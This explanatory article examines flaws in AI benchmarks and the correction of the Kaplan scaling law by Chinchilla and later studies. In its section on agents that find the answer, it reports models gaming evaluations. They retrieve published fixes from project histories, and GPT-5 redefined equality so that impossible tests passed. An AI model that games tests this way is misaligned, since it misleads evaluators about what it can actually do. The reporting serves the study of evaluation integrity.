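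The team also tested 36 instruction-following models and got similar results. But every model in the study had public weights, which the team needed to train it further. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on a closed model unless its developer lets them train it.

### Faulty items in coding and maths tests

Each task in SWE-bench Verified is based on an issue that programmers have already resolved in a public Python project. The model gets a description of the issue and the old code, and writes a change. It passes only if the changed code passes all the tests, which the model has not seen. When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, it tried to remove bad tasks by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidates, and it kept 500.

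Progress had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising 6 points in six months, so OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details of implementation that the description did not specify. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.
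- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

The figure of 59.4 percent covers only tasks that OpenAI picked because a strong model often failed them, so it is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the error rate would be 16.4 percent, and a model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score 83.6 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which were worth 6.2 percentage points. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had information about the parameter from a later version of the software.

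OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder, a news site, suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated test can make its rivals look better. However, some of the evidence of contamination concerns OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.2.

Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Software agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent.

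Some of these faults raise scores. If the tests cover too little of what the description asks for, an incomplete solution passes. This was the label the engineers chose most often on 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, and the one the agents chose most often on 4.1 percent. The February audit was unlikely to find such faults, because it covered only tasks that a model kept failing.

The two sets of figures also imply that the best model passed at least 105 tasks that the engineers considered broken, although OpenAI did not say so. A pass rate of 80.3 percent means 587 tasks, but only 482 were unflagged or cleared in the engineers' review. Low test coverage could explain about 69 of the passes on broken tasks. The other 36 or more were on tasks where the engineers mainly saw faults that should have made passing harder. The model may have guessed, remembered or looked up the hidden requirements,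 or the engineers may have been too strict.

Faults that affect every model equally compress the differences between them. Suppose 20 percent of the tests reject every solution and 5 percent accept every solution. A model that can do 60 percent of the tasks scores 5 + 0.75 × 60, or 50 percent, and one that can do 90 percent scores 72.5 percent. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 22.5. The order can change only when a fault affects some models more than others, as when one model has memorized the function name that a test requires.

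Expert-written maths problems also contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a corrected version, released in June 2026, which dealt with errors in 42 percent of all the problems. The hardest tier launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model at the time scored about 5 percent. The corrected version of that tier has 43 problems, and OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on them in September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

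The two scores come from different sets of problems, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress exactly. But the corrections cannot account for most of it. Even if 42 percent of the problems in the original tier had been faulty, and a correct answer from the best model of 2025 had been marked wrong on every one of them, that model's true score would have been only about 47 percent.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

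A tester can measure the effect of a harness by running the same model on the same tasks and changing only the software around it. Small details of the harness can matter. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, note that a model trained with one chat format can fail dramatically when a test uses another, and that the handling of a single marker at the start of the text can considerably shift the results of Google's Gemma models. Zhang and colleagues had to raise the limit on answer length from 256 to 1,000 tokens because the default cut some models off mid-solution.

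ARC-AGI-3 provides a much larger example. It is a set of interactive environments, unrelated to the ARC science questions, and humans can solve all of them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for Astra on the same day: 62.7 percent with its Standard harness and 99.9 percent with its Provider Adapter harness.

The Standard harness does not depend on who made the model, so 62.7 is the figure to use when comparing Astra with other models. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features for managing context, which is the set of earlier moves and observations still available to the model as it works. The score of 99.9 percent therefore measures Astra together with some of OpenAI's software, and is more relevant to a customer who will get both.

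The choice of harness changes Astra's score by 37 points here, more than the gap between many models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 percent in July. Astra leads it by about 32 points with the first figure and about 70 with the second, but in the second comparison only Astra uses its maker's own software. These scores don't show how much Claude would gain from an adapter built by Anthropic.

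*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a uniform setup for testing all models on coding. A uniform setup may suit one model better than another, just as identical hyperparameters may suit one optimiser better than another. Publishing a score for each harness, as the ARC Prize Foundation did, lets readers see how much the results depend on the harness.

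### Agents that find the answer

A harness that gives a model tools may also give it access to the answers. SWE-bench Pro's tasks come from software projects whose fixes are often public, so a model with access to the web or the project's history can look for the official solution. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-tool company Cursor, reports that an automated audit of recorded runs found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63 percent of its successful attempts. The model's score dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis had already removed the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from project histories.

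The 63 percent is not the share of the score that was undeserved, since the model might have solved some of those tasks unaided. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, propose a way to separate the two. They ask whether the benchmark left a shortcut open, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. If an agent opens a file of hidden answers but submits its own work, the score stands. Where they can, they also compare the score with one from the same task without the shortcut:

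G = score with the shortcut − score without it

An agent that scores 1 with the shortcut and 0.3 without it has a gap of 0.7.

They applied this method to 2,385 recorded runs on 15 agent benchmarks. A language model judged the evidence, and further checks confirmed that what it cited was in the records. They found shortcuts and signs of their use in 67.0 percent of the runs on Frontier Science and 66.7 percent of the tasks on AutoLab. Where they had a score to compare with, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, so in the worst cases the whole score came from the shortcut. These gaps cover only exploited tasks with a comparison available, so the average score on an agent benchmark may be inflated by much less.

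An agent can get full marks by submitting a published solution, without breaking any rule. One AutoLab task asked for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts numbers in order. The task identified an optimal network of 60 comparisons that was already public. The agent submitted that design, left no trace of having searched for one itself, and got full marks. Finding a published solution is often sensible at work, but it is poor evidence that an agent could solve a problem nobody has solved yet.

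Researchers can also set tasks that have no honest solution. The computer scientist Reiter, in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, describes a 2025 experiment by Zhong and colleagues, who changed the tests for programming tasks so that, for example, a function had to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. A model could pass only by cheating, such as by redefining "equals" so that every comparison came out true. GPT-5 cheated most often of the models tested, in 76 percent of cases. The experiment measures how often models cheat when they can't pass any other way. They may cheat far less often on tasks they can solve.

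### The cost of private and fresh tests

New or secret questions help against leaked answers, but not against unequal practice or faulty grading. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, recommends secret tests under strict access controls, tests that change every month, and questions generated at the time of testing. It also recommends that organisations outside the leading laboratories run these tests.

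Secret tests take a lot of work to write. About a third of the problems written for GSM1k failed review, even though they needed only primary-school arithmetic. For GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, experts write private tasks and trained reviewers grade the results, which OpenAI describes as resource-intensive. The secrecy is also incomplete, because testing a closed model means sending the questions to the company that runs it. For GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues assumed that companies would not train on the questions, but kept a few problems back in case they did. A company can also get a higher score by luck if it can try many private variants of its model on a secret test, as on Chatbot Arena.

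Outsiders cannot check a secret test for mistakes, either. OpenAI, which did not create SWE-bench Pro, could audit 731 of its tasks only because they were public. As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95 percent on it. The public could then inspect the old questions, but they would become useless for testing later models.

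A test that changes every month has to be small or costly. With 100 new questions a month, a score of 70 percent has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so most monthly changes would be noise. The new questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones. The organisers can correct for this by running a few old models on every new set, but they have to pay for those runs and keep access to the old models.

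Generating questions automatically is cheaper than writing them by hand. A program can turn one problem into thousands by changing the numbers, and use each version only once. But Zhang and colleagues point out that these variations cover a tiny part of the possible problems. A model can still solve them by memorising the method for that template, though not by memorising the answer.

Models trained after a test is published may have seen its questions in their training data. Even a model trained earlier can find the answers if it can search the web during the test. Reiter cites a 2025 study by Han and colleagues in which some models' performance on question-answering tests fell by 15 percent when the researchers blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosted some of the test data. Blocking the whole web would prevent more of this leakage, but it would also make the test less like ordinary work,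 in which programmers and researchers routinely look things up.

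## The Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws

Developers can usually afford to train a large language model only once, so they have to decide in advance how big to make it and how much text to train it on. They base this decision on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many smaller training runs. The first influential scaling law, from 2020, led developers to build models that were too big for the amount of text they used. In 2022, researchers corrected it and tested their correction by training a large model.

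### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

Both laws relate four quantities:

- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- D is the number of tokens the model trains on.
- C is the compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations that training takes.
- L is the loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of about 1.95, the natural logarithm of 7.

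For each training token, the model does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed compute budget, doubling the model's size means halving the amount of training text.

A power law has the form y = k·x^p, so multiplying x by a given factor multiplies y by a fixed factor, whatever value x starts from. In the 2020 study, loss was proportional to N^(−0.076) when data and compute were plentiful, so each doubling of N lowered the loss by about 5 percent. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, which makes it easy to extend far beyond the data.

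### The 2020 law

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that represent the vocabulary and word positions. The training text was up to 23 billion tokens long and came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A standard run had 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, so it went through the full text several times. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

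To find the best size for each budget, the team compared the models' training curves. A small model gets through more text for the same compute, so it leads at first. Its loss then levels off and a larger model overtakes it. The team noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute, adjusted for the number of tokens per step, and fitted power laws to the results:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

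Most of any increase in compute should therefore go into a larger model. The team wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". They also advised developers to stop training early, when the loss was still about 10 percent above the level it would eventually reach. They estimated that a model trained this way needed 65 percent less compute to reach the same loss than a model 2.7 times smaller trained almost to its limit.

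Kaplan and colleagues knew that their equations could not hold forever. They found that the loss fell as C^(−0.050) when developers split compute (C) in the best way, but that a limited amount of data (D) kept it from falling faster than D^(−0.095). If D grows only as C^0.27, that limit falls roughly as C^(−0.03), so at some point the first equation predicts a lower loss than the data limit allows. They estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10^23 operations, but warned that the figure could be ten times higher or lower.

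### Three estimates of the best split

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all. They then estimated the best split in three ways:

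1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time. At 1,500 levels of compute, they found which run had the lowest loss, much as Kaplan and colleagues had done.
2. They chose nine budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, giving larger models less text so that the total compute stayed the same. For each budget, the final loss formed a valley when plotted against model size, and they fitted a parabola to find the bottom.
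3. They fitted a single formula for the loss to the final results of all these runs.

| Estimate | Exponent for N | Exponent for D |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |

All three methods gave nearly equal exponents for model size and data, so the two should grow at about the same rate. The team repeated the second method on two other datasets and got exponents for N of 0.50 on web text and 0.53 on computer code. The first method implies about 20 tokens per parameter at every scale, which became known as the Chinchilla ratio after the model the team later trained. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) and *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language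 Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) traced Kaplan's higher exponent to how the 2020 team had counted parameters and trained small models.

### Deriving the best size from the loss formula

The formula in the third method is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on limited text.

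Since D = C/(6N), the loss at a fixed budget depends only on N:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

A larger N makes the second term smaller but the third term larger. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and collecting the powers of N on one side gives:

N^(α+β) = (αA/(βB))·(C/6)^β

Taking the root shows that N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)). Because D is proportional to C/N, it also follows that D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)).

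If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half. If the loss from limited data shrinks faster than the loss from limited size, β is larger than α and more of the compute should go into parameters, because a smaller increase in data is enough to keep up with the increase in parameters. The same reasoning explains a similar puzzle that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes in Kaplan's results, where doubling the data lowers the loss by more than doubling the parameters does, yet most of the compute goes into parameters.

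Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gave α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, hence the exponent of 0.46 for N. A later refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, which Pearce and Song quote, raised it to 0.51, in line with the other two methods. The refitted formula, which the examples below use, is roughly:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

### What to do with a thousand times more compute

For a training budget of about 10^20 operations, the two laws give roughly the same optimum, a model with about 1 billion parameters trained on about 20 billion tokens. Their results diverge as the budget grows. With 1,000 times more compute, Kaplan's law multiplies the parameters by 1,000^0.73, or about 155, and the tokens by 1,000^0.27, or about 6.5. The Chinchilla law, with an exponent of about one half for each, multiplies both by about 32.

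| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 |
| 1,000 times the compute, Kaplan | 155 billion | 129 billion | 0.8 |
| 1,000 times the compute, Chinchilla | 32 billion | 632 billion | 20 |

Both plans use the same compute for training, but Kaplan's produces a model almost five times as large.

### Why so many models trained on 300 billion tokens

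OpenAI used Kaplan's analysis to plan GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, cites the analysis as the reason for training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". For example, the 3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 took about as much compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model almost ten times smaller. OpenAI trained eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each.

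Other developers followed. DeepMind's Gopher was the largest of six models in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which started at 44 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues listed the largest models of the time in which every parameter is active for every token:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
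| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

Porian and colleagues also write that Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, but developers did not follow it exactly. A rough calculation from Kaplan's published constants suggests that the best use of GPT-3's compute budget would have been a model with about 500 billion parameters trained on only 100 billion tokens. OpenAI trained a much smaller model on more text. MT-NLG took about 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. Kaplan's law implies about 30 percent more text for that increase, but MT-NLG's developers used 10 percent less. The law explains why developers favoured size, but they probably also settled on 300 billion tokens because they were copying GPT-3.

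Developers were also relying on the law far outside the range anyone had tested. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest model in Kaplan's study, and Gopher's budget of about 6 × 10^23 operations was close to the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected their equations to break down. This is similar to extremal Goodhart, since developers chose their models using a relation that had been shown to hold only for much smaller ones.

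### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on almost five times as much text. It had as many layers as Gopher, but each was half as wide.

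The refitted formula shows why this should help. Gopher's limited size adds 0.05 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.13. For Chinchilla, the figures are 0.08 and 0.07. The smaller model loses 0.03 on size but gains 0.06 on data, so its loss should be about 0.03 lower. That looks like a tiny improvement, but Chinchilla did much better on most benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
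| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Natural Questions (facts, 64 examples in the prompt) | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions, no examples) | 29.5% | 43.6% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

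Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. It also beat MT-NLG, which was more than seven times its size, on most tests where both had scores. In 2021, forecasters had predicted an average of 63.4 percent for the best MMLU score in June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that in March 2022.

Luck can explain little of Chinchilla's improvement in test scores. The team chose the model's size from loss curves before training it, rather than training many large models and picking the one with the best scores. The standard error of an MMLU score is also only about half a point, and Chinchilla gained 7.6 points.

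Leaked test questions are a more serious concern, because Chinchilla trained on almost five times as much text as Gopher, and that text was more likely to contain them. Hoffmann and colleagues warned about this for tests of text prediction, where Chinchilla beat Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench, which they considered less exposed, but they did not measure how much leakage affected either score.

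Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in more than size and data. It used the optimiser AdamW instead of the older Adam, and the team found that AdamW gave better results on smaller models. They also changed how the model split text into tokens, which helped with mathematics and chemistry. Some of the gain therefore came from better training methods. A smaller experiment avoided this problem by training two models with the same settings and the same budget of 10^21 operations. One had 4.7 billion parameters, close to the best size under Kaplan's law, and the other had 2.8 billion, close to the best size under Chinchilla's. The smaller model finished with a lower loss.

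The test compared only two large models, so it is good evidence that Gopher was too big but weak evidence for an exact ratio of training tokens to parameters. Porian and colleagues cite several later studies in which the Chinchilla law also led to better models than Kaplan's did.

Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher, but its text was no less toxic. The team generated 25,000 samples from each model and scored them for toxicity with an automatic classifier. The average scores were almost the same, at 0.081 for Gopher and 0.087 for Chinchilla.

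### Training past the Chinchilla ratio

Developers have kept using far more data than they did before 2022. Many of them no longer aim for 20 tokens per parameter, though, because that ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so over the model's lifetime:

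total compute ≈ 6ND + 2NT

Here T is the number of tokens the model processes for its users. Both terms grow with N, but only the first grows with D. It therefore makes sense for a developer who expects heavy use to train a smaller model on more text.

According to the refitted formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's size, would reach the same loss after training on about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 30 percent more compute, but processing each token in use would take half as much. Its total compute would equal Chinchilla's after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use and would be about a quarter lower after 10 trillion.

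Kaplan and colleagues noted that smaller models take less compute to run, and Hoffmann and colleagues presented this as one of Chinchilla's advantages. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) added the cost of running the model to the Chinchilla formula. They found that developers who expect about a billion requests should train smaller models for longer than the Chinchilla ratio implies. In the 47 models they trained, quality kept improving as they increased the training data, up to 10,000 tokens per parameter.

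A table compiled by Epoch AI shows how far developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had moved by the middle of 2025:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | July 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 32.5 billion | 18 trillion | 554 |
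| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 32 billion | 14 trillion | 438 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 |

Llama 3-70B has as many parameters as Chinchilla but trained on more than ten times as much text. EXAONE 4.0 took about 2.7 × 10^24 operations to train. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could have trained a model with about 150 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. Under the refitted formula, that model's loss would be only about 0.02 lower than EXAONE 4.0's, and running it would take almost five times as much compute. The real difference in loss may be larger, because Sardana and colleagues found that formulas fitted only at ordinary token-to-parameter ratios overestimate how much extra text helps at extreme ratios.

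Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 tokens per parameter, fewer than Chinchilla's 20, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It trained on 484 tokens for each of the about 32 billion parameters that are active at a time. The active parameters largely determine how much compute the model needs per token, while the full trillion determine how much memory it takes up. Hoffmann and colleagues measured their ratio on models that use every parameter for every token, so neither of Kimi K2's ratios is directly comparable with 20.

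## Why the first scaling law was wrong and how it was corrected

Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.73 for model size in 2020, but Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, found about 0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate schedule, which was the same in every run of the 2020 study. Two teams tested this explanation in 2024 and found that it accounts for very little of the difference.

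### How errors on small models tilt the line

On logarithmic axes, the exponent is the slope of the line through the best model sizes at several small budgets. An error that halves the best size at every budget shifts the line down without changing its slope, but an error that affects only the smaller budgets changes the slope.

The faults in the 2020 analysis all made the best model size look too small at low compute budgets, and their effect faded as the budget grew. Suppose the budgets in a study span a factor of 1,000 and the true exponent is 0.5, so the best size should grow by a factor of about 32. If a fault halves the measured best size at the smallest budget and has no effect at the largest, the best size appears to grow by a factor of 63, and the fitted exponent is 0.6. The fitted line is right at the largest budget in the study, but at 10,000 times that budget it recommends a model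 2.5 times too large.

### One correction at a time

Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected its faults one by one. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs on two collections of web text, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. After each correction, they recalculated the best model size for each compute budget and fitted a new line.

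| Method | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 study | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

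The right-hand column gives the range of the best ratio of tokens to parameters across budgets. In the reproduction, the best ratio appeared to fall from more than a thousand at the smallest budgets to about eight at the largest. After all the corrections, it was almost the same at every budget, as Hoffmann and colleagues had found.

The largest single drop came from counting the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues had left vocabulary parameters out of their count of model size because doing so made some of their other laws more consistent across networks of different depths. They also left out the last layer's arithmetic, perhaps because the layer shared its parameters with the table that represents tokens at the input. Looking up a token takes almost no computation, but scoring 50,000 tokens requires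 many multiplications. In Porian and colleagues' smallest model, the last layer holds 4.8 million of the 5.2 million parameters, so the 2020 method counts only about 6 percent of the compute. In their largest model, it counts 92 percent.

This let small models train on too much text for a given nominal compute budget. The smallest model got almost 16 times as much as it should have. Small models therefore performed best too often at small budgets, so the estimate of the best model size there was too low.

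The warm-up had a similar effect. Developers usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training, and the 2020 study did this over 3,000 steps, or about 1.57 billion tokens, for every model size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters would train on only 100 million tokens and stop about a sixteenth of the way through the warm-up. A model could finish the warm-up on a small compute budget only if it was very small and trained on a lot of text. A model with 900 million parameters would train on 18 billion tokens, so the same warm-up would do it little harm. When Porian and colleagues shortened the warm-up to one token per parameter, the exponent fell to 0.602.

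Porian's team next tested Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation. The 2020 schedule lowered the learning rate over 131 billion tokens, but at the budgets the team studied, the best runs never used more than 10 billion. The learning rate had therefore fallen by less than 1.5 percent when these runs ended. The team trained seven model sizes at each budget, each with a schedule that finished when the budget ran out. This lowered the loss substantially, especially at larger budgets, but it hardly changed which size was best, and the exponent fell only to 0.571.

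The remaining fault was using the same training settings for every model. Each training step processed about half a million tokens, so a model with 5 million parameters would reach 100 million tokens in fewer than 200 steps, which is probably too few to learn well. Porian and colleagues searched for the best learning rate, batch size (the amount of text per step) and one other setting of the AdamW optimizer on models of up to 108 million parameters, then extended the trends to larger ones. The resulting settings ranged from about 41,000 tokens per step and a learning rate of 0.013 for the smallest model to about 1.3 million tokens and 0.0024 for the largest.

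With these settings and a constant learning rate, the exponent was 0.497. Extending the line to Chinchilla's compute budget gave a model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's. Learning-rate decay is therefore not necessary for the Chinchilla result.

Even the small differences between exponents matter when extrapolating to Chinchilla's budget, which was about 23,000 times the largest one that Porian and colleagues used to fit their lines. Over that range, an exponent of 0.571 gives a model about twice as large as an exponent of 0.497, if both lines start from the same point.

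The search for settings used runs of 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the Chinchilla law recommends, and so may have favoured that ratio. Porian and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much. The old settings already suited small models with long training runs, because those runs had enough steps, so further tuning would have gained them little. They tuned only on RefinedWeb, but the same settings gave a similar exponent on OpenWebText2.

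### Kaplan's two exponents

Kaplan and colleagues first measured an exponent of 0.88. They knew that batches of half a million tokens were too large for small models, so they estimated how much compute each result would have needed with smaller batches. This adjustment lowered the exponent to 0.73, the value they recommended.

The published law therefore included a rough correction for batch size, but not for the last layer or the warm-up. Porian and colleagues checked this by combining their own tuned settings with the old warm-up and the old way of counting compute, and got an exponent of 0.717.

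When the law is extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute budget using the constants in the 2020 paper, the adjustment reduces the recommended model size from almost 4 trillion parameters to about 800 billion, which is still far more than Chinchilla's 70 billion.

### Deriving the error from parameter counts

Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra, using only published figures from the two original papers. They started from the Chinchilla formula and worked out what exponent researchers would find if they trained models as small as Kaplan's and left embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary and, in some models, word positions, out of the count.

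They needed a formula for the number of parameters left out. If a network keeps the same ratio of width to depth, the parameters in its main layers grow with the cube of the width, while the embedding parameters grow only in proportion to the width. The embedding parameters are therefore proportional to the cube root of the rest:

N_total = N + ω·N^(1/3)

N is Kaplan's parameter count. Pearce and Song estimated ω at about 47,491 from the sizes of the models in the Chinchilla study. The embeddings add about 4.7 million parameters (83 percent of the total) when N is 1 million, and about 47 million (less than 5 percent) when N is 1 billion.

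The Chinchilla formula has a term A/N_total^α for the loss caused by limited size. In very small models, N_total is almost entirely embeddings and grows as N^(1/3), so this term falls only as N^(−α/3). The derivation that gives an exponent of β/(α + β) for the best size then gives:

β/(α/3 + β)

With the refitted values of 0.348 for α and 0.366 for β, the exponent is 0.76 instead of 0.51. A model has to become eight times as large by Kaplan's count to double its actual number of parameters, so it seems that a much larger share of any new compute should go toward increasing model size.

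As models grow, the embeddings become a negligible share of the parameters and the exponent approaches 0.51. The true relation in Kaplan's units is therefore a curve, so the slope of a straight line fitted to it depends on the range of model sizes. Pearce and Song simulated training runs for 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion by Kaplan's count, close to the range in the 2020 study. The fitted exponent was 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with Hoffmann and colleagues' original ones.

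They then trained five tiny models, with 0.8 million to 4.6 million total parameters. Counting all the parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. They also compared learning-rate schedules, again counting all the parameters. The exponent was 0.46 with a single schedule for each model, as in the 2020 study, and 0.49 with separate schedules for six training lengths, as in the Chinchilla study. According to Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation, separate schedules should have lowered the exponent.

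### Where the two explanations differ

Both teams found that Kaplan's way of counting was the biggest cause of the error and that learning-rate decay mattered little. One team describes the counting error as missing embedding parameters and the other as missing compute in the last layer, but these are the same numbers when the embedding layer and the last layer share parameters.

They disagree about how much else went wrong. Pearce and Song tried to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, and the counting error alone was enough to account for it. Porian and colleagues tried to explain the raw exponent of 0.88, which also required accounting for the warm-up and the settings. Pearce and Song did not identify the warm-up problem, and they call the two sets of findings complementary.

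The algebra probably overstates the effect of the counting error slightly. It predicts an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78 from that error alone, while Porian and colleagues' models reached only 0.717 with the counting error and the long warm-up together. The comparison is rough, because the simulation included far smaller models. Porian and colleagues' experiments are better evidence about the warm-up and the settings, since they used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song's and roughly matched the 2020 study. They were still much smaller than Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments.

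Both accounts imply that the faults would have mattered less if Kaplan and colleagues had trained larger models. In larger models, the last layer is a smaller part of the network, a fixed warm-up is shorter relative to the run, and performance is less sensitive to the settings.

### Mistakes in the Chinchilla analysis

Hoffmann and colleagues also made errors. Their third method, the fitted formula, gave a lower exponent than the other two and implied about 70 tokens per parameter at large budgets, although they trained Chinchilla with 20 per parameter.

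Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat this fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. The original losses were not public, so the team recovered them from a published chart that showed each loss as a dot's colour. They got 245 data points, each accurate to about 0.01, and left out five outliers. Their fit raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.51 and lowered the best ratio to about 20.

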